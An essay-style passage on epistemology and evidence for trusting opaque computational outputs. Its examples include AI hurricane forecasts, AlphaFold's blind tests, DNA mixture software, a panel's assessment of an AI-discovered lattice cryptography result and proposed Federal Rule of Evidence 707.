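But one season is a small sample. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic, only one of which, Isaias, became a hurricane, and *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) counts 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific. The center issues a forecast every six hours, which gives hundreds to score, but forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together. The pattern of the model's lead has also varied. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2025 it slightly beat the official Atlantic forecasts up to three days ahead but not beyond, whereas in the eastern Pacific it led from two days to five. The model's lead in two seasons is stronger evidence of its skill than the exact size of that lead.

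The forecasters being compared with DeepMind's model can also look at its track before they issue their own. The center began using AI models in its daily work in 2025, after what the National Weather Service describes as thorough testing. When forecasters have departed from the model's track, they have on average made the forecast less accurate.

Some of that loss is deliberate. Forecasters prefer to adjust a track gradually, because officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had a much smaller average error than the official forecast, but its predicted track kept shifting. Franklin thought that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't measure steadiness, so an emergency manager could reasonably want a steadier forecast than the one with the smallest average error.

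A model with a good record on storm tracks can still get other parts of the forecast wrong. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, a global weather model from DeepMind, on storms from 2025. FGN produces many possible forecasts, as does the leading European physics-based system. For about 90 per cent of 41 storms, FGN's forecasts were clustered more tightly around the storm's true position than the European system's. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, and its range of forecasts did not properly reflect its uncertainty.

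People can sometimes correct such a weakness without understanding its cause. The AI model of the European weather centre (ECMWF) badly underestimated some intense storms. The centre's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that an added correction cut the error in those cases from about 70 knots to 23. The centre adds that every system still underestimates the peak of some storms that strengthen rapidly.

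### AlphaFold's blind tests

Someone has to measure a protein's shape to find out whether a prediction of it was right. Every two years the CASP competition asks research groups to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet made public, or are about to determine. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experiments. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) that 110 groups entered the 2024 round, which had 101 targets.

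The usual score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many of the protein's amino acids are close to their measured positions. In 2020 AlphaFold2 achieved a median of 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes as within the range of experimental structures. One assessor remarked that the group responsible, then still anonymous, had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. In response, another laboratory entered a protein whose structure it had been unable to work out from its X-ray data, so no one could have leaked the answer. AlphaFold2 scored about 80 on this protein and the next best groups about 55.

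Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no improvement in predictions for single proteins between 2022 and 2024, and think that most predictions already agree with the experiments as closely as experimental error allows. Some predictions may be more accurate than the experimental structures used to assess them. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that, for two of three targets from 2020, AlphaFold2's model fitted the raw laboratory data at least as well as the laboratory's own structure did. A published structure is partly an interpretation of such data, so testers who doubt it can compare both the structure and the prediction with the original measurements.

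Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data for 102 crystal structures. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal to map where its electrons are, then fit a model of the protein into the map. The published models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. The researchers also checked AlphaFold's confidence scores by measuring how far each amino acid in a prediction was from its position in the published structure.

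| AlphaFold's confidence score | Median error | Share with an error above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The confidence scores are informative, since errors grow steadily as confidence falls. But even in the highest confidence band, one in ten amino acids was misplaced by more than the length of a chemical bond. For a chemist who wants to fill a pocket in the protein, what matters most is the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Where confidence was at least moderate, 20 per cent of the predicted side chains differed from the published ones, and 7 per cent of the total clearly conflicted with the X-ray data. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were only 6 and 2 per cent. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as very useful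 hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment.

AlphaFold's reputation comes mainly from predicting the structures of single proteins. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that in 2024 the overall fold was predicted correctly for every target of this kind. For complexes of several proteins, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half to high accuracy. Predictions of RNA structures were mostly poor unless a related structure was already known. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, notes that AlphaFold3 did better than its predecessor, AlphaFold2, on the easier targets but not on the harder ones.

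A protein can become a CASP target only if a laboratory can determine its structure. Among the proteins that qualify, CASP chooses fairly hard ones; *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out that a newly solved structure picked at random is usually easier to predict. But the test cannot include proteins whose structures no experimental method can determine, and biologists need predictions most for those proteins.

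### DNA mixtures made in the laboratory

If four people have handled a knife, a swab of its handle may contain DNA from all of them. A forensic laboratory examines about 20 places in the genome where people often differ. Its equipment displays peaks at each place, showing which variants are present and roughly how much of each. One person has at most two variants at any place, but four people may share some variants, the faintest may not show up, and copying the DNA for analysis adds small false peaks. People are not good at working out whose DNA is in such a mixture. In 2013 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the same mixture to 108 laboratories, and 74 of them wrongly included an innocent person.

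Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele instead calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting those peaks if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture, divided by the probability of getting them if it is not. To estimate the two probabilities, the program tries many combinations of possible contributors and amounts of DNA, and gives more weight to those that would produce peaks like the ones observed. If the peaks would occur once in 1,000 times with the suspect's DNA and once in 10 million times without it, the likelihood ratio is 10,000. The probability that the suspect contributed also depends on the other evidence, so this ratio does not mean the odds that he did are 10,000 to 1.

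Nobody can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a bloodstain, but laboratories can run the program on DNA they have mixed from volunteers, so that they know exactly who is in the sample. The ratio should normally be above 1 for people who contributed and below 1 for people who didn't. In *Internal validation of STRmix* (2018), Bright and colleagues pooled such tests from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. With less DNA or more contributors, the ratios moved closer to 1 for both groups. A good program should do this, because the evidence is weaker in those cases.

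Laboratories can also test whether large ratios mean what they appear to. Write P(*E*|in) for the probability of peaks *E* if a person contributed and P(*E*|out) for the probability if the person didn't. Among people who did not contribute, the average likelihood ratio should be

Σ P(*E*|out) × P(*E*|in) ÷ P(*E*|out) = Σ P(*E*|in) = 1.

Because non-contributors' ratios should average 1, at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. A laboratory can check this by generating many thousands of random profiles, comparing each with a mixture and counting how many get a ratio that high. But the random profiles represent unrelated people. If the real contributor is the suspect's brother, the two share much of their DNA, and the suspect could get a high ratio much more often than an unrelated person would.

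The volunteers' DNA is also fresh and comes from a known number of people, whereas DNA from a crime scene may be old and the number of contributors may have to be guessed. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology judged that the evidence supported these programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which each person supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. NIST's *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review first published as a draft in 2021, concluded that there was not enough public data for outsiders to assess how reliable the analysis of mixtures is, including analysis done with this software. Laboratories had done many tests, but too few had published results in enough detail for anyone else to judge whether the tests covered a particular case. NIST did not claim that the programs are bad.

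### Two programs and one sample in People v. Hillary

Twelve-year-old Garrett Phillips was killed in Potsdam, New York, in 2011. Prosecutors charged Nick Hillary, a football coach who had dated the boy's mother, and part of their case was a trace of mixed DNA from under the boy's fingernails. Analysis with the program TrueAllele gave no statistical support for a match with Hillary. The prosecution then obtained an analysis with another program, STRmix, which did. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that processed the sample had not validated the program on its own equipment. The judge acquitted Hillary in 2016.

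The acquittal doesn't show which program was closer to the truth. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since a program that extracts less information from a faint sample may find nothing where another finds weak support. Someone could have learned more by making mixtures with a similarly tiny share of one person's DNA and running both programs on them.

William Thompson described another disagreement in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023). Results from STRmix and TrueAllele both favoured the view that a defendant had not contributed to a sample, but by a factor of 24 with STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million with TrueAllele. Thompson traced the gap to differences in the programs' assumptions and settings. The results would have seemed to confirm each other if the only question had been whether the DNA was more likely his or someone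 else's. But a juror given the figure of 24 would probably have felt much less certain than one given 16.7 million.

Agreement between two programs is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases and both are right in 90.25 per cent, so when they agree, they are wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time. If they are wrong together in 3 per cent of cases, both are right in 93 per cent, and an answer they agree on has a 3.1 per cent chance of being wrong, which is not much better than the 5 per cent for one program. STRmix and TrueAllele come from different developers, but both start from the same laboratory's data, so contamination of the sample would distort both results.

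### What 300 tests without an error show

Suppose a laboratory has tested a program on 300 mixtures and it has never included the wrong person. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 300 correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The laboratory can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.8 per cent. At that rate, a program used on 5,000 samples a year would make 40 mistakes. When no test produces an error, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so it takes about 30,000 correct results to show that errors are rarer than one in 10,000. A single error in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

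The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that future cases are of the same kind. Three hundred mixtures made from the same ten volunteers are weaker evidence than 300 made from different people, and the same is true of 300 forecasts that cover only ten hurricanes. If none of the tests involved more than three contributors, the 1 per cent limit doesn't apply to a mixture of five. We can't tell from the 300 results whether the real rate for such a mixture is 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

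### Cases harder than any test

Weather researchers have tested how models perform in conditions outside their training data. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still ‘outperform AI’ for extreme weather forecasts*, describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of places where the weather in 2018 or 2020 broke the local record set between 1979 and 2017. There were about 160,000 such heat records in 2020 alone. Two of the three AI models tested forecast that year's weather better overall than the leading physics-based model, but all three were worse on record heat. They tended to forecast temperatures that were too low, and the error grew the further the temperature exceeded the old record.

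Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached the opposite conclusion with newer AI models, which beat the European physics-based system on heat extremes, including record-breaking ones, in every region they examined. They attribute many of the earlier failures to how researchers had scored the forecasts. The models Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast. If 38 and 44 degrees are equally likely, a model trained to keep its average error small may forecast 41, and will then miss a record of 44 whenever it occurs. The newer models give a range of possible outcomes, which can include a 44-degree day.

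The newer models' success is encouraging, but nobody could have inferred it from the older models' results or from the newer models' results in ordinary weather. Researchers had to test the newer models on record extremes, which they could do because those extremes eventually occurred and thermometers measured them. Such a test may never be possible for a protein that no laboratory can measure.

When no human can do the analysis, nobody can honestly give an error rate for the output. Testers can still measure how errors grow as cases get harder, on cases they can check. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found, for example, that of 21 targets on which even the best prediction scored below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids. Anyone relying on a prediction for a protein much larger than those tested should expect it to be less accurate. They can only guess how much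 less, because extending the trend assumes that nothing new goes wrong at larger sizes.

It is often better to look for a consequence of the output that people can check. The biologist may be unable to determine her protein's structure, but she can change one amino acid that supposedly lines the pocket and see whether a drug still binds. If it binds just as well, she has reason to doubt the predicted pocket. If people can't check any consequence, the output may still help them decide what to try next, but it shouldn't be the only reason for an irreversible decision.

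### Computational reliabilism

Everything so far has assumed that a good record can justify believing an output that nobody can explain. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend this assumption in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Their view, computational reliabilism, comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows anything about that process. They argue that if someone believes a result because it came from a reliable computational process, the belief is justified even if the process is opaque.

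But a person deciding whether to accept a result can't simply see that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require reasons to think it is, and they name four sources of such reasons.

- *Verification and validation* check that a program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and that its results match the world. CASP is a form of validation.
- *Robustness analysis* checks whether a result survives reasonable changes to the assumptions. A laboratory could rerun a DNA mixture on the assumption of four contributors instead of three.
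- *A history of successful and unsuccessful uses* includes a model's record over several hurricane seasons.
- *Expert knowledge* lets people who know the subject judge whether the method suits the problem and the results are plausible.

The list is a useful set of questions, but it doesn't specify how much of each item is enough or what to do if the items conflict. Expert knowledge also helps least where the machine is well ahead of the experts. In 2025, a meteorologist who rejected DeepMind's forecast tracks as implausible could have been wrong more often than right.

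*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) mentions a criticism by Ramón Alvarado, who argues that assessors can't completely ignore a system's inner workings, because they need some idea of where its errors come from. The DNA programs support his point. People know which assumptions those programs make about faint peaks, so they know that small samples need more testing. For a neural network, they have to find the difficult cases largely by trial and error.

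### Choosing the class of cases

A method is reliable only for some class of cases, and any single case belongs to many classes. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and they have no agreed solution. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that between 2020 and 2024 Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, was better than physics-based models at forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones in general, but worse for the rare ones that turned suddenly. If the two types of model disagree about a typhoon heading for the coast, the AI model's forecast is more likely to be accurate if the storm is an ordinary one, but less likely if it is about to turn suddenly.

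Using the narrowest class that fits a storm helps only if forecasters can identify that class in advance. They can't tell that a storm belongs to the sudden-turning class until it has turned, and by then they no longer need the forecast. They would need a sign visible beforehand, such as weak winds around the storm, and a separate test of how well each model does when that sign is present.

Narrow classes also contain fewer tests. If a laboratory divides its 300 perfect results equally among ten types of mixture, it has 30 for each, and the upper limit on the error rate for each type rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10. If the classes are narrowed until every case has its own, none of them contains any tests.

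A sensible compromise is to choose the narrowest class that people can recognise in advance and that contains enough tests for the decision at hand. AlphaFold's confidence scores meet both conditions. A user sees the score before relying on the structure, and Terwilliger and colleagues had enough amino acids in each band to estimate the errors in that band. "About one in ten positions with this score is off by more than 2 Å" is much more helpful than "AlphaFold is usually right". Even this claim is about proteins that form crystals, so it may not hold for those that don't.

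### Including the users, the stakes and the certifiers

Schmidt and Blatt accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think that it assesses the wrong thing. A computer's output becomes a belief only when somebody reads it, and people read the same output differently. They give the example of a robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, whereas someone who helped to build the robot knows that the number isn't a guarantee and looks again. The program is equally accurate for both, but the novice will form more false beliefs. So an assessor has to specify who will use the system and what training they have had.

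Their main case is KIARA, a German project to develop a robot that explores dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory, and maps the radiation there. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead a police officer in a laboratory contaminated with gas or dust. It may also fail to show alpha or beta radiation where there are gamma rays. Testers who tried the map only on solid sources, with its designers reading the screen, would learn little about how safe it is when used by an officer who doesn't know these limits.

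Schmidt and Blatt also argue that how reliable a system has to be depends on the harm its errors could do. They draw on pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether a person knows something can depend on the stakes as well as the evidence. For example, a person may know that the bank is open on Saturday if little depends on it, but not know it on the same evidence if a mistake would be disastrous. Many philosophers reject this view and say that the stakes affect what we should do but not what we know.

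An assessor doesn't need to take sides, because the practical result is much the same. Suppose entering a room wrongly marked as safe would be 1,000 times as bad as putting on a protective suit unnecessarily. The officer should wear the suit unless the chance that the map is wrong is below one in 1,000. By the earlier arithmetic, establishing that would take about 3,000 tests without an error. If the project has done only 300, the officer should wear the suit, whether or not she counts as knowing the room is safe.

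Most users can't make such an assessment, which is why Schmidt and Blatt want an institutional division of epistemic labour. Certifiers would test the system together with its users, following recognised standards, and everyone else could rely on their findings. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model", a document listing the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Developers could provide this even for an opaque system, because it doesn't require a full explanation of every output.

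The proposal moves part of the problem to the certifiers, since someone has to judge whether they are any good. Schmidt and Blatt answer that expert communities should constantly scrutinise them, in a society where people are free to expose misconduct. NIST's experience with DNA software suggests that freedom to criticise is not enough if outsiders can't see the test results. A certificate for the radiation map should therefore list the rooms, radiation sources and operators that the certifier tested. If the certifier tested only solid sources, the officer outside a laboratory full of contaminated dust can see that the certificate doesn't cover what she is about to do.

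## Choosing a form of human assurance

The officer might rather have a colleague's word that the room in front of her is safe than a certificate for the radiation map. People who approve a machine's output often leave unclear what they are vouching for, and someone who can honestly vouch for one thing about it may know nothing about the rest.

### Four things a person can vouch for

A person can vouch that *the result is right*. Suppose a colleague in a protective suit walks through the room with hand-held detectors and reports that the map is correct. If he knows what his detectors can pick up and that nobody has moved anything since he left, the officer can enter on his word and ignore the map's record. The Lean and Mathlib communities gave this kind of assurance for the Riemann hypothesis. This assurance covers only one output, so the officer still knows very little about the room next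 door.

The certifier vouches for *the method* by stating that the map is reliable in rooms of a certain kind. She needs all the test results, including the failures, and a way for users to tell whether a new room is of that kind. Her word is enough if errors are rare enough given the harm they would do. For a forecast, this is often the only timely assurance, because nobody can check the result until it is too late to act on it.

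To vouch for *what the output means*, a person has to know what the program measures and what its users are likely to conclude from it. The map can be right about gamma rays and still mislead an officer who thinks it also covers alpha radiation. This assurance is never enough alone, because a false reading can come with a correct explanation of what it means.

A person or institution can also promise *to answer for the output if it is wrong*. The police force might promise to pay for the officer's treatment and to withdraw the map. The commander who makes this promise doesn't need to understand radiation, but does need the money and authority to keep it. A customer who uses tax software may want only the company's promise to refund any penalty. Such a promise isn't enough for the officer, because money can't undo a dose of radiation. She could take the promise as a sign that the force has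 tested the map carefully, but some institutions find it cheaper to pay occasional claims than to run tests.

The word "approved" at the bottom of a report could mean any of these things, so anyone who plans to rely on it should ask which one is meant.

### May an expert vouch for work she has not done?

Experts often pass on a machine's result without having worked through it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2011 that an expert shouldn't do this even with a human colleague's result. Bird and Hills (2024) quote her main example in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*. Matilda, an oncologist, was away when a patient's scans arrived. Nancy, a competent medical student, reviewed them but had time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis was pancreatic cancer. Matilda then gave the patient, Derek, this diagnosis, which was correct.

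Lackey accepts that Matilda may know that Derek has cancer. But her knowledge is *second-hand*, because she has only Nancy's word for it, and *isolated*, because she knows almost nothing else that bears on the diagnosis. Lackey holds that an expert with only this kind of knowledge isn't entitled to state the diagnosis flatly, since an oncologist ought to be able to explain or justify it at least in part. Laypeople have no such duty, so Derek could properly tell his family that he has cancer even though Matilda could not properly tell him.

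Bird and Hills do not share Lackey's intuition and offer cases that point the other way. In one, Sarah, a specialist in blood disorders, orders a blood test from her hospital's laboratory, which increasingly relies on an automated system. The laboratory sends her only the results for straightforward samples, but sends the underlying data when a sample is hard to interpret. If she interpreted the straightforward samples herself, she would waste time reaching the same conclusion as the laboratory. It seems perfectly proper for her to rely on the laboratory's result and tell a patient that he is anaemic.

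They also derive an odd consequence from Lackey's rule. Matilda is an expert on cancer but not on Nancy's record, which the hospital's administrators monitor. The rule therefore allows her to repeat what the administrators told her and to say that Nancy knows Derek has cancer. But it still forbids her to say that Derek has cancer, even though this obviously follows, since Nancy can know it only if it is true.

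Their main argument is that science couldn't work under Lackey's rule. They imagine Fabiola, a senior physicist who wants to establish a claim *q*. One of her teams shows by experiment that *p* is true, and another proves that if *p* is true then so is *q*. Fabiola announces all three results. She is competent to check both teams' work, but it would take her weeks, and she would probably be less reliable than they were. Bird and Hills also point to Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, who gave the public figures on infections and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Other people had done most of the analysis, and none of Whitty's many critics complained about that.

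Bird and Hills suggest that when an expert does seem to have done wrong, it is because the listeners had been led to expect more. In another of Lackey's cases, a NASA manager tells a congressional committee why the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up. It was his job to know, but he had neglected it and was repeating what a co-worker told him that morning. Bird and Hills change the story so that the intended witness falls ill and the committee calls a colleague from the audience, who explains that he is relying on the word of a very thorough investigator. The committee may be disappointed but has no reason to feel cheated.

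Bird and Hills seem right that experts may vouch for work they haven't done, and the colleague from the audience shows how to do so honestly, by saying whose work it is. But in their examples, someone who did the work can answer questions about it. If Derek asks how big the tumour is, Matilda can fetch Nancy, and Fabiola can send a critic to either of her teams. Many machine outputs, such as a neural network's prediction of a stroke, have no such person behind them. Sarah's arrangement also depends on the laboratory recognising difficult samples and passing them on, but a network that makes strange errors may be most confident about the scans it gets wrong.

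Bird and Hills's defence also covers only what the expert knows. In the earlier screening example, about 15 per cent of the network's alarms were correct. A radiologist with only the alarm to go on doesn't know that the woman has cancer, so even they would not let her say so. She can say that the network flagged the mammogram and that about 15 in 100 women it flags turn out to have cancer. That is an assurance about the method, and she can explain and defend it if she has studied the tests herself.

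### The assurance view of testimony

Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that when someone tells you something, they give you a reason to believe it by taking responsibility for its truth. This makes an expert's word different from evidence such as a thermometer reading. Suppose you see your neighbour leave home with an umbrella. You can infer that she expects rain, whether or not she wants you to know it. If she tells you that it will rain and the day turns out dry, you can complain to her, which you could hardly do if you had only seen the umbrella.

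Edward Hinchman developed a similar view in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005). He thinks that when a speaker tells someone something, she invites that person to trust her. A listener who treats her words merely as evidence declines the invitation, and the speaker may reasonably feel slighted. Philosophers call this family of positions the assurance view.

Critics, including Lackey, object that taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it any more likely to be true. A sincere but incompetent doctor may stand behind every diagnosis he makes. Defenders of the view can reply that a speaker's assurance gives a reason to believe her only if she is in a position to know what she is talking about. This is sensible, but it means that the reason depends largely on her competence. A hospital that asks a doctor to sign a network's report gets someone who must answer questions about it, but her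 signature makes the report more credible only if she knows something relevant or would have refused to sign a bad one.

### Sparrow and Flenady's testimony gap

The assurance view raises a difficulty about machines, which apparently can't take responsibility for anything. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that machine outputs can therefore justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for those outputs. The paper builds on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats asserting something as an action. Someone who says that an object is made of copper commits herself to further claims, such as that it conducts electricity, to defending what she said if challenged, and to acting accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and leave. The child doesn't grasp what would follow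 from the claim, and so doesn't really mean it.

Sparrow and Flenady's argument then runs as follows.

1. To assert something is to do something for which others can hold you responsible.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So machines do not assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So either a person vouches for an output or it gives nobody a reason to believe anything.

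Sparrow thinks that machines lack responsibility because they don't have the expressive faces and bodies that would let us tell remorse from an imitation of it. But the argument works equally well for anyone who accepts the second premise for other reasons.

Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for a machine already. When we read a fuel gauge, we are relying on its manufacturer or a regulator. Whoever vouches for a machine should usually be able to tell whether it is working properly. Other people must also recognise her as qualified, perhaps because she belongs to a professional body or has a record of sound judgment. If someone challenges her, citing the machine's output might excuse her but doesn't justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that it would be unfair to make people answer for outputs that they never vouched for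 and couldn't have assessed.

Reliabilists, who hold that a good record is enough to justify belief, will reject the step from "machines do not assert anything" to "their outputs give no reason for belief". Brandom's own example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red supports them. The parrot isn't reporting anything, but Brandom agrees that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together.

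Suppose a woman alone on an island finds a strange device washed up on the beach. Over two years, she notices that when its light turns on, a storm follows within a day 95 times out of 100. She doesn't know who made the device or what it is for. When the light turns on again, she surely has good reason to tie down her boat, although nobody has vouched for the device. Sparrow and Flenady would probably reply that she takes responsibility for her own conclusion, since they say that a person who has watched a machine track something over time is responsible for the beliefs she forms. But that is true of every belief based on evidence, including footprints, so it doesn't show that a machine's output is worthless until somebody vouches for it.

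They nearly concede the point by allowing that it may be enough for someone whose judgment her peers respect to have observed that the machine is reliable over time, even if nobody can explain how it works. This is much the same as Ortmann's answer to Koskinen, and as computational reliabilism with a named tester added.

The tester matters because most people, unlike the islander, haven't watched the machine for two years and must take someone's word for its record. They depend less on that person when they can check the record themselves. Anyone can compare DeepMind's published hurricane tracks with where the storms went. Outsiders had too little published data to check DNA software this way, so a user with no reason to trust the testers had little reason to trust the program.

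A person can also keep monitoring a system while it is in use, whereas a record covers only its past performance. Kelly and colleagues could adjust their network in London because they were still monitoring it. No one would warn the islander if her device began to fail. A hospital that buys a network should ask who has committed to monitoring it, as well as how it performed last year.

### A panel that explains what a result implies

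In November 2026, people who run secure computer systems wanted to know how some new mathematics affected them. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are designed to protect data and digital signatures against future quantum computers. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude had found a new quantum attack on lattices with a certain kind of structure, which both standards use. Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. On the day they were published, a new panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group gave its verdict in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

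A bank's security manager couldn't have told from the theorem alone whether to worry. It describes how the amount of computation the attack needs grows with *n*, the size of each structured block in the lattice. The growth is *quasi-polynomial*, which means roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. Cryptographers had expected it to be much closer to exponential. For example, if *n* is 256, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is 2⁶⁴ and 2ⁿ is 2²⁵⁶. If *n* is 65,536, the first is only 2²⁵⁶, while the second is 2 to the power of 65,536.

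The result is less alarming than it sounds because such formulas leave out constants, which are enormous here. The attack gains its advantage as *n* grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and add blocks to increase security. The panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer, and even those are far from feasible. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they can, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics.

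The panel was therefore vouching mainly for what the result means. Its reassurance about the standards would hold even if the theorem were false, because an attack that doesn't work is no threat. The reassurance does depend on the estimate of how many operations the attack needs, for which the panel used AI models. But the estimate was 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and if the models had overestimated by a factor of a trillion, the attack would still need about 2⁹⁶⁰.

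For other claims in the statement, the panel passes on Anthropic's word and says so, as Bird and Hills's honest witness did. It writes that Anthropic "said it found no improvement" in attacks by ordinary computers, or in quantum attacks on lattices without the special structure. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, instead writes as if the panel itself had found no quantum improvement against those lattices.

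Three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice systems, and anyone who relies on those papers needs the theorems to be true. Lean had checked the proofs, but Martin reports that, according to Anthropic, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers, and that no human mathematicians had independently checked the proofs by 1 December. The panel's assessment doesn't provide that check, because the panel does not claim to have gone through the proofs.

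Trust in the panel also depends on who is on it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group names 21 members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that Steve Weis, who announced the group, works at Anthropic but described the group as independent of the company. The group's website did not explain how it chooses what to review or whether it has any formal authority. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design the schemes behind both standards. Hardwig would let a layperson refuse to defer to an expert with a stake in the answer, but in such a small field the people best able to judge an attack have often worked on its target. The panel is easier to trust because it gave its reasons and Anthropic published the attack, so a rival who showed that the attack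 needs far fewer resources could embarrass the 21 named members.

NIST (2026), which issues the standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in the standards. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the agency gave no technical details. NIST's statement explains almost nothing beyond what the panel's does. But NIST can withdraw or replace a standard, which the panel can't, so the security manager learns from the statement that the body responsible for these standards still supports them.

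Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) made an announcement that gave readers less evidence to go on. They said that they had separately found other weaknesses, in cryptography that now protects the internet, and that these did not affect NIST's new standards. They did not identify the cryptography, presumably because doing so would help attackers, so readers have to take their word for it. The companies are moving their own systems to the new kind of cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. This is the best public sign that they believe their claim, but it does not show that the claim is true.

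### Proposed Rule 707 and the missing witness

A court has to decide whether a jury may hear a machine's result. If an expert in a US federal court relies on an AI program, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires her to have enough data and reliable methods, and to have applied those methods reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules, was worried about parties who present a machine's result without an expert. A witness might run a facial recognition program and present its match without knowing how the program works. The opposing lawyer can't cross-examine the program and would learn nothing about how it works by cross-examining the witness.

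The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded by proposing a new Rule 707. In its original form, the rule would have applied Rule 702's tests to any machine-generated evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence instead of keeping it out.

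A lawyer's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) objects that AI outputs "do not constitute testimony and do not express human opinion". Sparrow and Flenady would agree, but this is a poor reason to reject the rule. The rule applies the test for expert witnesses because a program's unreliable method can mislead a jury in the same way a person's can, and it can do this without treating the program as a witness.

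Commenters also disagreed about whether courts should always require an expert to explain AI evidence. Some thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. In May 2026 the committee preferred a compromise. The redrafted rule "ordinarily" requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows a court to accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. In its explanatory note, the committee mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies with low error rates. It also advises courts to ask whether testers validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it.

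The note is stricter about opaque systems. If nobody can explain the process, a court should usually find that the party hasn't shown that the method is reliable. But the party can still do so if an expert describes how the system was trained and, for example, validation studies show few errors. The committee thus asks for something close to what Ortmann wants, a trustworthy person who can answer for the system's performance.

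An expert can't replace validation tests, because a fluent witness could make an untested program sound dependable, leaving the jury worse off than if it had seen a good validation study. But jurors still need an expert to explain whether the study covers the sample in this case and what the result means. A witness who had only run the software couldn't have told them why the two DNA programs in Thompson's example gave such different figures. The committee's "ordinarily" therefore seems about right, provided that courts also ask the expert for the tests.

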